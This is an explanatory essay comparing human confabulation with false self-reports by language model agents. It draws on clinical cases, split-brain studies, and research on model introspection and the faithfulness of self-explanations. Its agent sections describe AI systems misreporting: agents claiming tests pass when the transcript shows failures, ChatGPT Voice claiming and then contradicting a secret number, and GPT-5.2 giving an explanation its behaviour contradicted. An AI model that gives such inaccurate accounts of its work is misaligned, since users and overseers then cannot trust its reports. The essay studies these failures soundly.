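# Which checks that limit human confabulation are missing in language model agents

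## What confabulation is and what normally catches it

Confabulation is a false report that a person makes without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is false. For example, a man who retired twenty years ago is asked what he did yesterday and answers that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. The philosopher William Hirstein gives this example in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 collection on confabulation. He traces the term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who applied it in the early 1900s to the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Later writers extended it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and to healthy people with false memories.

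A language model agent carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading their results. It usually finishes with a written summary of its work, and some of these summaries are false. Most people do not confabulate about what they did an hour ago. The patients who do have usually lost some process that would have stopped the false report, so each kind of patient helps identify a check that an agent may lack.

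### Lying, delusion and ordinary error

Confabulation, usually called "honest lying", differs from lying because the speaker does not intend to deceive. Patients with memory disorders have a motive to lie, since a plausible answer makes them look healthy, but Hirstein reports a consensus among researchers that they are not lying when they confabulate.

In his 1995 chapter *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch contrasts confabulation with delusion. Confabulating patients lack the elaborate system of beliefs that some psychiatric patients fiercely defend. When confronted with the truth, they cling to their story or drop it in deference to the examiner, and they seem indifferent either way unless they have begun to act on it. The border is not sharp, and StatPearls, a clinical reference, leaves open the possibility that confabulation and delusion lie on one spectrum.

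Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from confabulation, because remembering is partly reconstruction and everyone misremembers at times. Hirstein separates the two by saying that a healthy person who makes up a memory will eventually notice. He defines confabulation by six conditions. The person makes a claim, believes it and feels confident of it. The thought behind the claim is ill-grounded, meaning that a faulty process produced it. The person does not know this but should, in the sense that a normally working brain would have rejected the thought.

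Falsity is not among the six. A Korsakoff's patient who names the wrong day four times and then correctly says that it is Tuesday has probably not recovered. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* likewise argues, from the theory of memory, that the same confabulatory process can produce a true representation or a false one. Falsity is still worth keeping in the definition because it is the part that an observer can establish from a record. But because confabulated reports can be true, a correct report in a test does not prove that anything checked it.

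### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians divide confabulations by what sets them off. A provoked confabulation answers a question, as when a patient asked to name the forty-fourth president of the United States gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know." A spontaneous confabulation comes without a prompt, and some patients act on it. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a man who tried to leave his hospital room to buy clothes because, he said, a taxi was waiting downstairs. The systematic review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the division to Bonhoeffer in 1901 and says the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman later gave it its present names.

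Dalla Barba and La Corte object that some confabulations fit neither term. In studies that classified confabulations by content, by far the most common type was a habit mistaken for an event, in which the patient reports a past routine as something he did on a particular day. Bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of the total.

Ordinary confabulations are hard to spot. One patient said that her illness began with a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. The story sounds plausible unless the listener knows that she was 67. Another patient, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had only come to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient himself needed a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A listener who judges by plausibility alone cannot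 catch such reports. A check is therefore a process that tests a candidate report against something other than its plausibility and can stop or change the report.

### A false answer, then a failed check

Hirstein's *Brain Fiction* (2005) explains confabulation in two stages. First, damage to a system that supplies knowledge, such as memory, sight or the sense of one's own body, causes it to produce wrong information or none. A patient with only this damage admits the problem and seeks help. Confabulation also requires damage to the executive processes in the frontal part of the brain that test and correct information from memory and perception.

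Some patients lose their memory without confabulating, which is the main evidence that confabulation requires two separate failures. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of patients with damage to either the hippocampus or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*. People need the hippocampus to recall events in vivid detail. Patients with hippocampal damage generally know that their memory is poor, and the review found no equivalent of confabulation among them. Confabulation is associated with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and midline of the frontal lobes. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a separate review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions.

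Moscovitch describes how this checking works for memory. A specific cue can bring a memory back automatically, but many questions supply no such cue. Retrieval then becomes a form of problem solving, which he calls strategic retrieval. The person frames the question, uses general knowledge to narrow it, and looks for a cue that will bring back the right memory. They then check whether what comes back answers the question and agrees with everything else they know. If it doesn't, they search again or give up. Frontal damage can disrupt both the search and the check. The most common error in these patients is to give a sparse answer or none, because they never start the search. They confabulate when the search brings back something wrong and they don't check it.

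Moscovitch's patient HW, aged 61, had widespread frontal damage after a brain haemorrhage and the surgery to treat it. HW told an interviewer that he had been married for four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. When asked how he had managed this in four months, he laughed and said that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer told him that his record showed more than thirty years of marriage to the same woman. HW agreed that this was very strange, then said that he had been married before and divorced. Moscovitch calls the claim of a four-month marriage a primary confabulation. The adoptions are secondary confabulations, which HW produced to reconcile that claim with having grown children.

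Burgess and Shallice (1996) reached a related model by starting with healthy volunteers. They analysed how the volunteers recalled recent everyday events, identified the control processes involved, and argued that damage to different processes would produce the different patterns seen in patients. Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues (2006) developed the strategic retrieval account further.

Later work suggests that the checking processes may survive but not start. Confabulating patients usually have no doubts about their memories, a certainty known as the feeling of rightness. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial, proposes that rival memories never compete in these patients, so no uncertainty arises to trigger verification. After treatment, patients produced fewer confabulations, had little certainty about those that remained,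 and knew more about their deficits. They improved within about three weeks, which the paper argues would be too fast if the injury had destroyed the processes.

If confabulation comes from a failure of monitoring, confabulating patients should accept false statements even when the task requires little memory search. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested this with the semantic illusion, an error that healthy people also make. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" and miss that it was Noah (Beucler, 2025, *Moses illusions, fast and slow*). The 2010 experiment asked participants to accept or reject statements containing such errors. A complete statement supplies its own cue, so performance depends mostly on the check that follows retrieval. The experiment compared confabulating patients, patients who did not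 confabulate, and healthy controls, and varied how close the wrong word was in meaning to the right one, from very close to unrelated.

In all three groups, the size of the illusion depended on how close the wrong word was in meaning to the right one. Both groups of patients had more trouble than the controls with related words, so this difficulty doesn't distinguish confabulators. Only the confabulating patients also accepted an unusual number of statements in which the two words were unrelated. The researchers explain the pattern by two separate monitoring processes after retrieval. Because the result concerns general knowledge, it extends the account beyond patients' memories of their own lives, which provided most of the earlier evidence.

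Some researchers dispute this account. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review by the neurologist Armin Schnider, reports that patients who act on spontaneous confabulations do no worse on tests of executive function than equally amnesic patients who do not confabulate. Moscovitch's answer to such findings was that the standard tests mostly detect damage on the outer side of the frontal lobes and can miss damage in the region that matters. Dalla Barba and La Corte link confabulation to lesions in more than twenty brain areas and attribute it to a distorted sense of personal time. A fault in memory retrieval does not explain the case of M.L., a patient described in the British magazine *The Psychologist*. Her confabulation did not vary with how hard a memory was to retrieve, and she added invented features when she copied a simple drawing in front of her.

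These objections count against a single all-purpose monitor, and Hirstein doubts that one exists. Patients can be of sound mind in most respects and still fail to notice one glaring error. He suggests people may have a set of monitoring abilities, each covering some kinds of representation. If so, a person can lose one ability and keep the rest, and a machine could have some and lack others.

Schnider's review finds that filling gaps in memory accounts for some momentary confabulations, the kind that questions provoke, but has no association with the spontaneous kind that patients act on. StatPearls still gives an older explanation as the working hypothesis, that patients invent answers to cover gaps in their memory or to avoid embarrassment. This does not explain HW's first answer. His married life was not a gap in his memory, he volunteered errors with little prodding, and he held to them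 when the interviewer offered him the truth. Moscovitch accepts gap-filling only for secondary confabulations such as the adoptions. He also observes that patients most often give no answer at all, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to fill every gap.

The dispute affects which remedy would work. If confabulation were only gap-filling, telling people they may say "I don't know" might cure it. But a person who has no doubt about a wrong answer will not say that.

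### What a check needs

HW's interview shows that some parts of a check can be present while another is missing. The interviewer supplied a record that did not depend on HW's own account. HW compared the two and found the result strange, but his belief did not change. A working check needs a record separate from the report, a comparison between them, and a way for the result to change what the person or system finally says.

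A check can also fail by flagging too many harmless cases. Someone who rejected every statement in the Moses experiment would have caught every false one, but without distinguishing them from the true ones. Judging a check therefore requires both its hit rate, the share of real cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a check has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the false reports and 95 of the 950 true ones. About two thirds of its warnings are then wrong, and people who receive them may stop reading them.

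The human evidence points to six checks:

- Access to the causes of one's own actions. Split-brain patients lack it when they explain a choice that the other half of the brain made, as in the well-known case of a man who justified pointing at a shovel by the chicken he had seen.
- Reality monitoring, which separates what a person perceived from what he imagined or generated himself.
- Reality filtering, Schnider's name for a fast process that marks a memory as not applying to the present.
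- Noticing evidence against one's own report, which fails in patients who deny their paralysis.
- Recognising one's own choices and words, which fails when people defend a choice that they did not make.
- Correction by other people.

### How an agent comes to report on its work

A language model takes in text, called its context, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The context has a maximum length. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the tools, manages the context and stores memory.

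Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The scaffold puts the request in the context, along with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the call is a command to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context, which shows that three tests failed. The model then outputs its next step based on the enlarged context. This loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model outputs a closing message instead of another tool call. The transcript is the full record of the messages, tool calls and tool results.

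In several common arrangements, an agent may write its closing message without access to some of the original results. When a long task outgrows the context, many scaffolds have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. The model can then no longer read any result the summary left out, and a mistake in the summary carries over into later work. Some scaffolds keep stored memory, notes that the agent can load in a later session, when the facts may have changed. An agent may also hand part of its task to a subagent, another run of a model with its own context. The subagent often returns only a short report, and the main agent never reads the tool results behind it.

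The model generates its final report the same way it generates every other output, from what is in its context and the tendencies it learned in training. If the failed tests are still in the context, the model is more likely to report them truthfully. It may still write "all tests pass", because such reports very often end that way. A final report is an overclaim when it credits the agent with work that the transcript shows the agent did not do.

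To detect a plausible confabulation in a patient, a clinician must ask relatives or compare several interviews, because nobody keeps an exact record of a person's life. An agent's scaffold can keep a word-for-word record of the agent's work, so a separate record usually exists. The open question is whether anything checks the agent's report against that record before the user reads the report.

### Whether a model can confabulate

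Some writers object to using the word "confabulation" for language models. Hirstein's definition requires belief, and it is far from settled that models have beliefs. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that patients genuinely believe their explanations, and describes only a "structural analog" in models, which generate plausible explanations without access to the causes they describe. According to *Confabulation* (2024), the newer word is popular partly because, unlike the common alternative "hallucination", it does not imply that models have sensory experiences, but both words come from psychiatry and liken a model to a person.

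Behavioural definitions of confabulation avoid the question of belief, but they disagree with one another. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific errors, counts any text that is fluent, plausible and factually wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies errors by what happens when conditions change. An error is a confabulation if the model gives the wrong output no matter what is changed short of retraining, and a semantic illusion if the model has the relevant information and errs anyway. By that definition, an agent that reports passing tests with the failed results in its context has not confabulated. Clinical usage is wider. HW said he had been married for four months although he knew roughly how old his children were, and he is a textbook case of confabulation. The wider usage is more helpful for agents, because the right information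 was available to them in many of their false reports.

The clinical meaning can be kept without assuming that the agent believes its report. An agent confabulates when its transcript shows that its report is false, it gives the same account when asked again in neutral terms, and neither its written reasoning nor its behaviour under different incentives suggests an attempt to mislead. "Without intent" and "without awareness" then mean that tests have found no evidence of either, and better tests could change that conclusion. It may remain unclear whether a single false report is confabulation or deception. Comparing the report with the transcript would expose either one, but the two probably need different remedies.

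*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 study, takes the same behavioural approach in applying Kopelman's clinical types to a model. It uses measurements as proxies for three clinical features: low entropy (the model puts most of its probability on few possible next tokens) for confident delivery, an elaboration ratio for storytelling, and the gap between the model's stated and actual confidence for failed self-monitoring. The scheme sorts answers into six categories. On 50 answers labelled by hand, it agreed with the labels with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

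The study collected 200 answers to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, 29% in the spontaneous style and 37% in the provoked style. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the questions. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

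The clinical labels fit only loosely, because every item was a direct question. By the clinician's criterion, every false answer was therefore provoked, and "spontaneous" here means only confident and elaborate. The refusals are not evidence of a working check, because a model that declines most questions and gets 3% right may be declining indiscriminately, which would give it a high hit rate but also a very high false alarm rate. Results from one model of this size also tell us little about how often the much larger models behind current agents refuse or invent answers. The study does show that changing a single setting can make a model invent answers instead of refusing, without changing what it learned in training.

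## Explaining an action without knowing its cause

A person who knows why he did something can reject a false explanation of it. Split-brain patients show what can happen when a person doesn't know. In the early 1960s, the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen treated severe epilepsy in Los Angeles by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Michael Gazzaniga, a graduate student of the brain researcher Roger Sperry, began testing what each hemisphere could do alone in these patients.

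### Two split-brain cases

Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of what a person sees and mostly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe how Gazzaniga flashed a picture on one side of a screen so that only one hemisphere received it. The picture appeared for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for eye movements to matter. Patients could name what appeared on the right but not what appeared on the left, though they could pick that out with the left hand.

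*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014), a review that Gazzaniga co-wrote, retells the best-known case. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The experimenter asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, to match the snow. When the experimenter asked why he had picked them, he said it was simple, because the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed." His speaking hemisphere had never seen the snow, so he explained the shovel with the only picture it had seen.

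Another patient, P.S., could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. The experimenters flashed the written command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, and he stood. When they asked him aloud why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Marinsek and colleagues report a similar test in which the patient insisted that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

Needing to stretch is a good reason to stand up, so a stranger would have believed it. The experimenters knew it was false only because they had supplied the real cause. Several of the tests on language models described below use the same method.

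### Gazzaniga's interpreter

Gazzaniga called the left hemisphere an interpreter because it produces explanations that make the person's behaviour seem coherent. LeDoux and colleagues connect this to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens is stressful and that they act to reduce it. A patient whose body has just done something he did not start feels such a mismatch, and giving a reason for the action removes it.

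The same tendency appears in memory tests. Marinsek and colleagues describe an experiment in which split-brain patients saw scenes with a common theme and later had each hemisphere's memory of them tested. The left hemisphere falsely recognised new scenes that fitted the theme, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. From this and other evidence, they propose that the left hemisphere specialises in forming hypotheses and the right in rejecting those that conflict with the evidence. If they are right, the surgery cuts the speaking hemisphere off from part of the system that would check its guess, as well as from the fact it needs. The proposal is broad, though, and the review cites several findings against it.

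Two checks failed in these cases. The patients had no access to the cause of their actions, and they did not say "I don't know." Either check would have been enough to prevent a false explanation. The man whose left hand chose the shovel could not have given the snow as the reason, but he could have said that he didn't know the reason.

### How divided the patients are

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of patients whom researchers have tested for decades, and surgeons now rarely perform the full operation. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on several sides of the debate, stresses how much the patients differ. Surgeons cut all the main connections between the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others.

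The hemispheres are also less completely separated than the classic accounts suggest. Split-brain patients can report that something appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where it appeared, using either hand or even speech. Early patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify what they saw. Some information may cross through deeper brain structures that the surgery spares, and the hemispheres may also cue each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. The review concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether such a patient has one consciousness or two.

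The shovel case does not depend on the answer. It requires only that the content of the snow scene did not reach the part of the brain that spoke, and most patients do fail to compare the shape or identity of objects across the two halves of their vision. The small numbers matter more, because we cannot learn from a few memorable replies how often such patients invent a reason and how often they admit that they have none.

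### The stocking study

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found a similar pattern in people with intact brains. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have affected them when interviewers asked directly.

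Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about why anyone would do such things. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness, so she cites the knit as her reason. Such an explanation may happen to be correct, but an onlooker could have given it too. This suggests testing whether people have access to the cause of their behaviour by checking whether their explanations contain something that a well-informed observer could not have supplied.

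The study is weaker evidence than the split-brain cases in one respect, because the effect of position shows up only across the group and nobody can tell whether it decided a particular shopper's choice. Position may also have worked indirectly, if people inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they looked at. Still, the shoppers had not lost any connection in the brain. Ordinary people can lack access to the cause of a choice they just made, and can give a reason without any sign of doubt.

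### Planting a thought in a model

Language models learn from text in which people often explain themselves, so a model can give a plausible reason for an action whether or not it has access to the cause. Conversation alone cannot show whether it has that access. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore inserted a known internal state into models made by the AI company Anthropic and tested whether the models' reports changed with it. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and could not have come from the model reading its own earlier output.

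The method is called concept injection. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported the injection before the concept's word appeared in its answer.

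Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most successful models tested in 2025, detected the injection in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so this check has a low hit rate but a false alarm rate near zero. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain these detections.

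Some failures resembled the split-brain cases. After an injection of "ocean," one model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had shaped the answer, but the model didn't report it. Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection. An agent at work is closer to this unprompted case, because nobody warns it that something unexpected may be influencing its actions.

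### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of answers for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

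When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could partly read the content of the injection, their errors should have been related to it. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection barely changed, but the right word appeared much less often at most of the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

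The controls also show that part of Qwen's raw detection rate comes from a readiness to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims, so some of the detection is real.

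Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a model detected an injected concept internally but did not report it. They injected the concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether an injection had occurred. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. They also converted the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. These intermediate answers differed clearly between the two conditions late in the network, but the difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

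Giving the model a document on how such introspection could work raised its probability of answering "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without an injection. The same document made a larger Llama model less accurate. Asked which of nine concepts had been injected, the Qwen model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread." Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes related words more likely in any case, so picking the right word from a list does not prove that the model recognised the thought.

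The denials may come partly from training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B, another downloadable model, detects injections. Some internal features push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates other features that suppress them, so the model can then answer "yes." Detecting an injection and naming what was injected rely on largely separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

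The same study shows that training also creates the ability to detect injections. Before any training as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a second model, whose developers had published each stage of training, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers.

These experiments show that models have some access to their internal states, and that this access can be greater than their output suggests. They do not show that a model can find the cause of an action. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance with no reason behind it, whereas an agent's decision to delete a file depends on many ordinary states at once. To explain that decision, the agent would have to identify what those states represent, which is the part models most often get wrong.

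### Whether self-explanations predict behaviour

Other researchers test the explanations that models give for ordinary answers. They call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer. In the best-known test, which resembles the stocking study, the experimenter adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer and its explanation leaves out the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. Tests of this kind found unfaithful explanations in many models.

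Results with other methods were mixed. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested explanations against the model's own later answers. For example, if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, removing them should change the answer. Faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks that the study advised against trusting such explanations in general. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also doubts that self-explanations come from introspection, partly because models may give the explanations users want to hear. But it considers the existing tests unsuitable too. A model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

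The hint test is now much less useful because newer models mostly ignore the hints, and researchers can check whether a model admits to following a hint only when it follows one. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replaced it with a test of prediction. A model judges a case, for instance whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

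gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, gains ranged from 11% to about 37%.

A plausible explanation might help predict behaviour whatever its source, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out about onlookers. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. There was no sign of such an advantage in the reasons shoppers gave for choosing their stockings.

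Still, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, misled all five models used as predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that when the numbers were equal, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In the tests on income, however, changes in education or occupation led to misleading explanations more often than changes in sex or race. The researchers interpreted this as difficulty describing how the important factors combine, not as an attempt to hide bias.

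The older and newer results are compatible because a hint test checks whether an explanation names one particular cause, while the prediction test measures how much explanations reveal on average about a model's general criteria. Someone who knows he is usually cautious can predict his own behaviour well and still be wrong about why he stood up just now. Mayne and colleagues also note that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, in which case the advantage need not come from introspection at the time. An agent's self-explanation is therefore useful evidence about what it tends to do, but weak evidence about why it took a specific step.

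### A choice that was never made

The split-brain patients' actions had causes that the speaker had no access to. With a language model, a user can also ask about a fact that does not exist.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." A model's internal state at that point depends entirely on the text it has processed, which was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

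In a comparison condition, the context included the secret choice, number 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability, so they can keep to a choice once it is in the context. When a model stated a choice of its own, its later answers matched the option it stated first in about 99% of cases. Its explanations also gave reasons for that choice, even though random sampling had produced it. When the context contained a reason as well as a choice, the models reported that reason.

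The argument rules out a choice specific to one run, but not a standing preference. A model might lean towards option 7 every time, and a later answer of "7" would reflect that leaning. It would still be false to say that the model had picked 7 earlier in this game.

The same thing happens in a product that people use. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In each game they asked it to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. Each time, it said it had chosen one. A program tracked which numbers were still consistent with its answers, and in every game none were left by the seventh turn. In one game the first six answers left only 73685. The experimenter guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. In four games, when the experimenter gave up and asked for the number,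 ChatGPT invented one that contradicted most of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten. Five games in one language on one account cannot reliably show how often this happens, but the explanation does not depend on the rate.

Models store intermediate computations to save time, but the text completely determines them. The only randomness is in sampling the next token from the probabilities the model has computed. A number that the model never wrote down therefore leaves no trace. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot hold a secret. It needs private memory, which some newer systems provide by keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. An agent that can write to a file could also record its choice there.

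Suppose an agent's model gives 60% probability to editing a file and 40% to deleting it, and the random draw selects deletion. The context and the model's internal states may explain why both options were likely, but nothing in the model explains why deletion was selected this time. If the agent gives a decisive reason, that reason is made up. If the scaffold later replaces the original text with a summary, the model can no longer reconstruct even the states that made deletion likely.

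### Saying "I don't know"

Better access to internal states cannot help when there is nothing to find. The only accurate reply is then to say so. The split-brain patients in the published examples did not do this, and ChatGPT Voice did so at most once, when it said "I forgot." Even that reply was wrong, because it implies that there had been a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the assistant should have been honest at the start of the game, when it could have said that it could not keep a secret number and offered to guess instead.

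Training a model to express more doubt would not be enough, because it might refuse indiscriminately, as the small model in the trivia study may have done. Macar and colleagues show the opposite risk, that a habit of denial can hide something the model has detected. But warranted doubt can be separated from habitual denial to some extent. When the researchers trained one small addition to the model's activations, the model detected far more of the concepts it had not been trained on, with no rise in false alarms.

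"I don't know" works as a check only if the model says it more often when it lacks the answer than when it has it. Shkolnikov's two conditions offer a simple way to measure this. The experimenter would ask the same question with and without a recorded choice in the context, allow "I made no choice" as an answer, and count how often the model gives that answer in each condition.

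## Telling what was observed from what was imagined or inferred

ChatGPT Voice had no chosen number to remember. More often, a person has a memory but is wrong about where it came from. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of deciding whether one took one's medicine or only thought about taking it. In psychology, source memory is memory of where a piece of information came from, and reality monitoring is the part of it that separates perception from imagination.

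### Memories carry no labels

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out a theory of reality monitoring in 1981. People use general knowledge to fill in what they see and hear, and may remember things that never happened as a result. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls wondering what then keeps people's memories from becoming entirely fabricated.

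The theory grew into the source monitoring framework. Its central claim is that the brain does not label memories with their source, so people have to infer the source from a memory's qualities. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists these qualities as sensory detail such as colour or pitch, details of time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work that produced a thought. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. On average, memories of real events have more sensory detail and context, and fewer traces of mental work, than memories of imagined events.

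Because these are only averages, an event imagined vividly enough can be mistaken for a real one. In one experiment, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to think they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice. In another study, described in Nautilus, researchers planted a false memory, and 52% of participants came to believe the event had happened to them.

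The speed of people's judgements also supports the framework. In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson, Kounios and Reeder found that people became accurate about the source of imagined items sooner than that of perceived ones. This difference makes sense if the two judgements depend on different evidence, which comes to mind at different rates. There would be no obvious reason for it if people simply read a label stored with each memory.

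People can also check a memory more slowly, against other things they know. A train ticket in a coat pocket makes a remembered journey more credible, and a companion who remembers the day differently makes it less so. But people usually rely on the quick judgement based on the memory's qualities.

### What healthy people get wrong

Garrison and colleagues tested 45 adults with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy." In some trials the participants received both words, and in others only the first, and had to think of the second. After each block of 24 pairs, they received the first words again, mixed with new ones, and had to say for each whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not encountered the pair.

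People recognised 90% of the word pairs they had completed themselves and 83% of those they had received whole, after a correction for guessing. But when they mistook the source of a word, they were more likely to call an imagined word perceived than the reverse. Psychologists call this an externalising bias. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of thinking something up, so when they don't, they conclude that the word came from someone else.

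The bias was about equally strong whether people heard the pairs through headphones or read them, and whether they spoke the completed pairs or only thought them. But overall accuracy varied. People more often mistook the source of imagined words when they heard the pairs, probably because silent speech resembles heard speech more than it resembles print.

*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 47 adults. Participants correctly remembered whether they had seen or imagined a word about 85% of the time, and whether they or the experimenter had spoken the word pair aloud about 92% of the time. Here too, they more often credited their own words to the experimenter than the reverse.

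### Separating ability from bias

These percentages can mislead, because someone who answers "perceived" to everything gets every perceived word right. Researchers therefore use a measure called d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

In this task, calling an imagined word imagined is a hit, and calling a perceived word imagined is a false alarm. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 0.50 gives 0, 0.80 gives about 0.84, and 0.20 gives about −0.84. A person with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20 has a d' of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

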